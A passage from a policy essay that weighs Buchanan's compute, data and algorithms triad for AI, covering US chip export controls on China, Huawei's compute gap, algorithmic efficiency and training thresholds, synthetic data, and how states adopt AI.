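### Did the controls build up China's chip industry?

Buchanan warned in his paper that chip controls could spur China to make its own chips. Huawei's sales seem to support this. The company expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, an article in the newsletter Dossier.

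China's capacity is still small by comparison. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out how many chips that power would run. They estimated that the site could run about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Each 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, and together the chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

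That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range would be about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Comparing two sites could mislead if China spread its chips more widely, but the national figures also show a large gap. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Those chips would match about 690,000 H100s, or roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2 alone. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia this year. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, largely because export controls limit its ability to expand.

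The warning was right about demand, but the controls have so far also limited how well Chinese suppliers can meet it. Nobody knows how large China's chip industry would have become without the controls. China had wanted its own chips for decades, and Beijing has itself been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), which relays *New York Times* reporting.

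Gaps in the controls may have helped Huawei too. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan for ChinaTalk, said that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. Buchanan replied that a more aggressive option would have been to use the foreign direct product rule to ban nearly all such exports, without waiting for the Dutch and Japanese to agree. TSMC may also have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, in which case some of Huawei's sales depended on Taiwanese rather than Chinese manufacturing.

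DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*).

At least one other Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, still relied on American hardware for training. Parekh notes that it trained its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026 with the help of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. After the November rule, Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to rent more Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

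## Is the three-part division sound?

Critics object that the triad leaves out important inputs, that its parts are not separate, and that counting inputs does not show how countries use AI. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, and Sastry and colleagues discuss the triad by name, but most of the others address the wider idea that a few inputs explain progress in AI.

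### Talent, energy and money

The best evidence that the triad is missing something comes from CSET, which also published Buchanan's paper. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that CSET ran in June and July 2022. The researchers compiled a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or held technical AI jobs in industry, and analysed 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities. CSET's *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports results from the same survey, so the two publications are not separate evidence.

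Respondents picked the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field and rated the reasons for its success. Ninety percent called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. The 90 percent deserves some caution because people were in effect rating their own abilities, but answers to another question followed a similar order. If their budget doubled, 52 percent would first hire researchers or engineers, about a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

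CSET concluded in a report that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for promoting AI. Micah Musser, the report's lead author, used the results to argue against compute-first policy in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT* (The Hill, 2023). He called language models "important but anomalous", noting that they made up about three-quarters of the latest models in a widely used database, although a far smaller share of researchers worked on them.

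The anomaly soon became central to the industry, as OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months after the survey. The heaviest users of compute had also worried most about running short. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was holding back progress towards more general models, though only for a small minority of researchers. Export controls and training thresholds target that minority. So although the survey is good evidence against spending a whole research budget on chips, it is only weak evidence against denying them to a rival's leading developers.

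Respondents also expected compute to matter less in future. While 59 percent strongly agreed that it had driven the past decade's progress, only 40 percent said the same of the next decade. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31 to 53 percent. So far, though, training compute is still growing very fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts its growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, which is slower than the more than elevenfold a year implied by OpenAI's 2018 measurement.

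The usual defence of leaving talent out of the triad is that it works through all three inputs. Sastry and colleagues and the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) both take this view. A list of what goes into an AI system need not include the people who build it, so the defence works if the triad is meant to explain the technology. It works less well if the triad is meant to guide policy. Buchanan's paper ties visas and education to algorithms, so an official who ranked compute first might neglect both and then find that there are too few engineers to design chips.

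Buchanan later treated talent as a separate factor. Buchanan and Collins (2025) write in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Grand Bargain* that AI progress depends as much on talented people as on technology and computing power. They cite a Georgetown study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of top AI researchers in the United States came from abroad.

Buchanan had already extended the list in the December 2024 interview at CSIS, where he said that current AI needed large amounts of capital, chips, data and electricity, but did not include algorithms. He said he was not really worried about America's supply of capital, chips and data, but wanted to be sure that the country could build enough power.

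Buchanan and Collins support this worry with an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net capacity between 2005 and 2020. China now produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity.

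One can count electricity as part of compute, since chips can't run without it. The triad then remains complete, but "compute" covers two different shortages. China has the electricity but lacks chips, while the United States may not have enough electricity to run the chips it has. These shortages need different policies, since an export rule won't help anyone get a permit for a transmission line.

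Money is harder to fit into the triad, because it buys all three inputs. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name the same three factors as Buchanan but say that spending would be another reasonable way to look at progress, since it is what the most senior decision-makers control.

### Algorithms that save compute

Hernandez and Brown, who both worked at OpenAI, mainly studied how much compute better algorithms save. They retrained image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019 and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The number of operations fell 44-fold. The most efficient network needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as much calculation on each pass. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have made hardware about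 11 times more efficient. The two gains multiply, so they would cut the cost of reaching AlexNet's level nearly 500-fold.

Estimates for language models are higher, and they vary. The common figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho raised this to a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

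*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16- to 60-fold progress per year for models from 2023 to 2025. It measures how much less computing power later developers need to match a level of capability already reached, and it includes improvements from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text.

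These rates matter for any rule that fixes a number of operations. Suppose a regulator examines every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order. Three years later, a developer could match a model that had only just reached the threshold with much less:

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
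| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 50× | 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

At tenfold a year, the equally capable model would take about a third as much compute as GPT-3, and the regulator would never look at it. (The last row implies about one four-hundredth of GPT-3's compute, which is hard to believe and suggests the highest rates cannot last.) *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually a developer might train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Kembery therefore argues that governments should also regulate access to algorithms and data.

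### Do better algorithms need more compute?

A single yearly rate implies that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They write the compute a new method needs as *C* / *f*(*C*), where *C* is the compute an old method needs to reach the same performance. When *f*(*C*) grows with *C*, the new method saves a larger proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones.

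They first changed the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured the effect on the compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, a type of network that transformers largely replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for other improvements brought the total to a factor of about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated a factor of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

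The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance, and by extending the trend they estimated 352-fold at the compute budgets of 2023. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data added a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

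The first two factors account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with compute. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new algorithms may therefore have come from developers using a few good ones at ever larger scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding and gives an extreme version of it. Researchers conventionally multiply the quality of algorithms, *A*, by training compute, *T*. The alternative caps the benefit of algorithms at the available compute:

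usual model: capability = *A* × *T*

scale-dependent model: capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *A* = 100 and *T* = 10, the usual model gives a capability of 1,000 and the alternative gives 100. In the alternative, doubling *A* from these values has no effect, while doubling *T* raises capability to 400.

If something like this is true, chip controls also slow a rival's progress in algorithms. That makes the controls more powerful, but it also means officials can no longer treat compute and algorithms as separate inputs. The same paper suggests that cause and effect might run the other way, with researchers developing algorithms suited to large scale because their compute was growing. In that case, researchers in a country short of chips might find different algorithms that work well at small scale.

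The experiments were tiny by current standards. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many, and the team did not test improvements in data or post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for this kind of effect in published models and found it negligible. The new results challenge Ho's earlier work. Ho takes them seriously but calls the extrapolation heroic.

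They also don't justify fixed thresholds. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the comparison implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

Buchanan never claimed that the inputs were independent. His paper uses AlphaZero to show that compute can replace collected data. Economists likewise distinguish labour from capital, although a firm can replace workers with machines. The dependence is a stronger objection to ranking the inputs than to distinguishing them, because a shortage of one makes the others more valuable. Buchanan and Collins make the same point about espionage. They write that because China is short of compute, techniques that get more out of it are "almost certainly incredibly valuable" to Chinese spies, and that American companies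 probably guard these techniques less well than earlier generations guarded nuclear secrets.

### When compute becomes data

Algorithms and data are also hard to separate. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in that time, yet the two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Epoch AI therefore suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

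Developers use compute to make some of this data. Synthetic data is data that one model generates to train another. In a related technique called distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, which learned to imitate an earlier language model called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute Google had already used to train BERT, so the saving didn't come from a better algorithm alone.

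Reinforcement learning converts compute into data more directly. A language model attempts a problem, using compute on every attempt, and a program picks out the attempts that worked to serve as training examples. People still have to build the problems and the checking programs, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* cites an analysis that found GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

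This limits Buchanan's claim that a supervised system cannot learn a fact missing from its training data. The claim still holds for facts that no amount of computation can work out, such as where a particular submarine is today. But a model can find a proof or a working program that is not in its training text, because a checking program can confirm that it is right. AlphaZero had already done the equivalent in chess and Go, and reinforcement learning on language models extends the method to mathematics and software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have benefited as much.

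A country with plenty of chips can therefore generate some of the data it lacks, so withholding datasets from it would achieve less than Buchanan's paper implies. The exception is data that a model cannot infer or simulate, such as a patient's medical history.

### What countries do with AI

A country could lead in all three inputs and still use AI badly. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) object to treating AI as a race that the owner of some key resource will win. Their example is the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee's comparison of data to oil and of China to OPEC. They think AI's main political effect will be on how governments learn whether their policies are working.

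Democracies learn from elections, protests and the press. Autocracies hear less criticism and may turn to machine learning as a substitute, but a system trained on official records will reproduce the officials' mistakes. If the police use arrest records to identify likely dissidents, for instance, they will arrest more of the same kinds of people, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. In a democracy, the people affected can protest and sometimes get the system changed, whereas an autocrat may never find out that it is wrong.

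Farrell (2023) says he wrote *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* in response to the historian Yuval Harari, who had argued that AI favours tyranny. He was not criticising Buchanan, who had also rejected the idea that China's data assured it of victory.

General-purpose models have weakened Farrell and colleagues' point that success in one application, such as recommending videos, does not easily carry over to another, such as autonomous weapons. The same model can help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations and military planning, uses that CNAS (2026) lists for the most advanced systems. The argument about feedback does not depend on this point, though the essay supports that argument with examples rather than measurements.

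Buchanan now separates the inputs to AI from its use. He told ChinaTalk that the United States and China are competing to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to adopt them for national security. He said that compute "really helps" with the first, and that a lead in chips gives a government time, but a government that wastes the time gets "zero points". His example was the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War but Germany used more effectively at the start of the Second.

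He may understate how much compute matters in the second competition. A company needs chips both to train a model and to run it for foreign customers, and CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* treats building that infrastructure as central to the competition. China set up an $8 billion AI investment fund in 2025 and followed it with a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure in 2026.

Military adoption seems to depend more on organisation. Buchanan judges it by how quickly defence and intelligence agencies can start using a newly released commercial model, including on classified systems. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, according to CNAS. China's military is trying to build language models into its command and intelligence systems.

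Buchanan and Collins propose a bargain that covers all three competitions. The government would help companies get electricity, recruit foreign researchers and protect their models from spies. In return, companies would help the government understand AI and use it for defence and intelligence. The essay still calls China's inability to make advanced chips in large numbers its "one devastating disadvantage", but most of its recommendations concern things that the triad does not list, such as technical staff for the government. The Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts, but by late 2025 many had left or lost their jobs.
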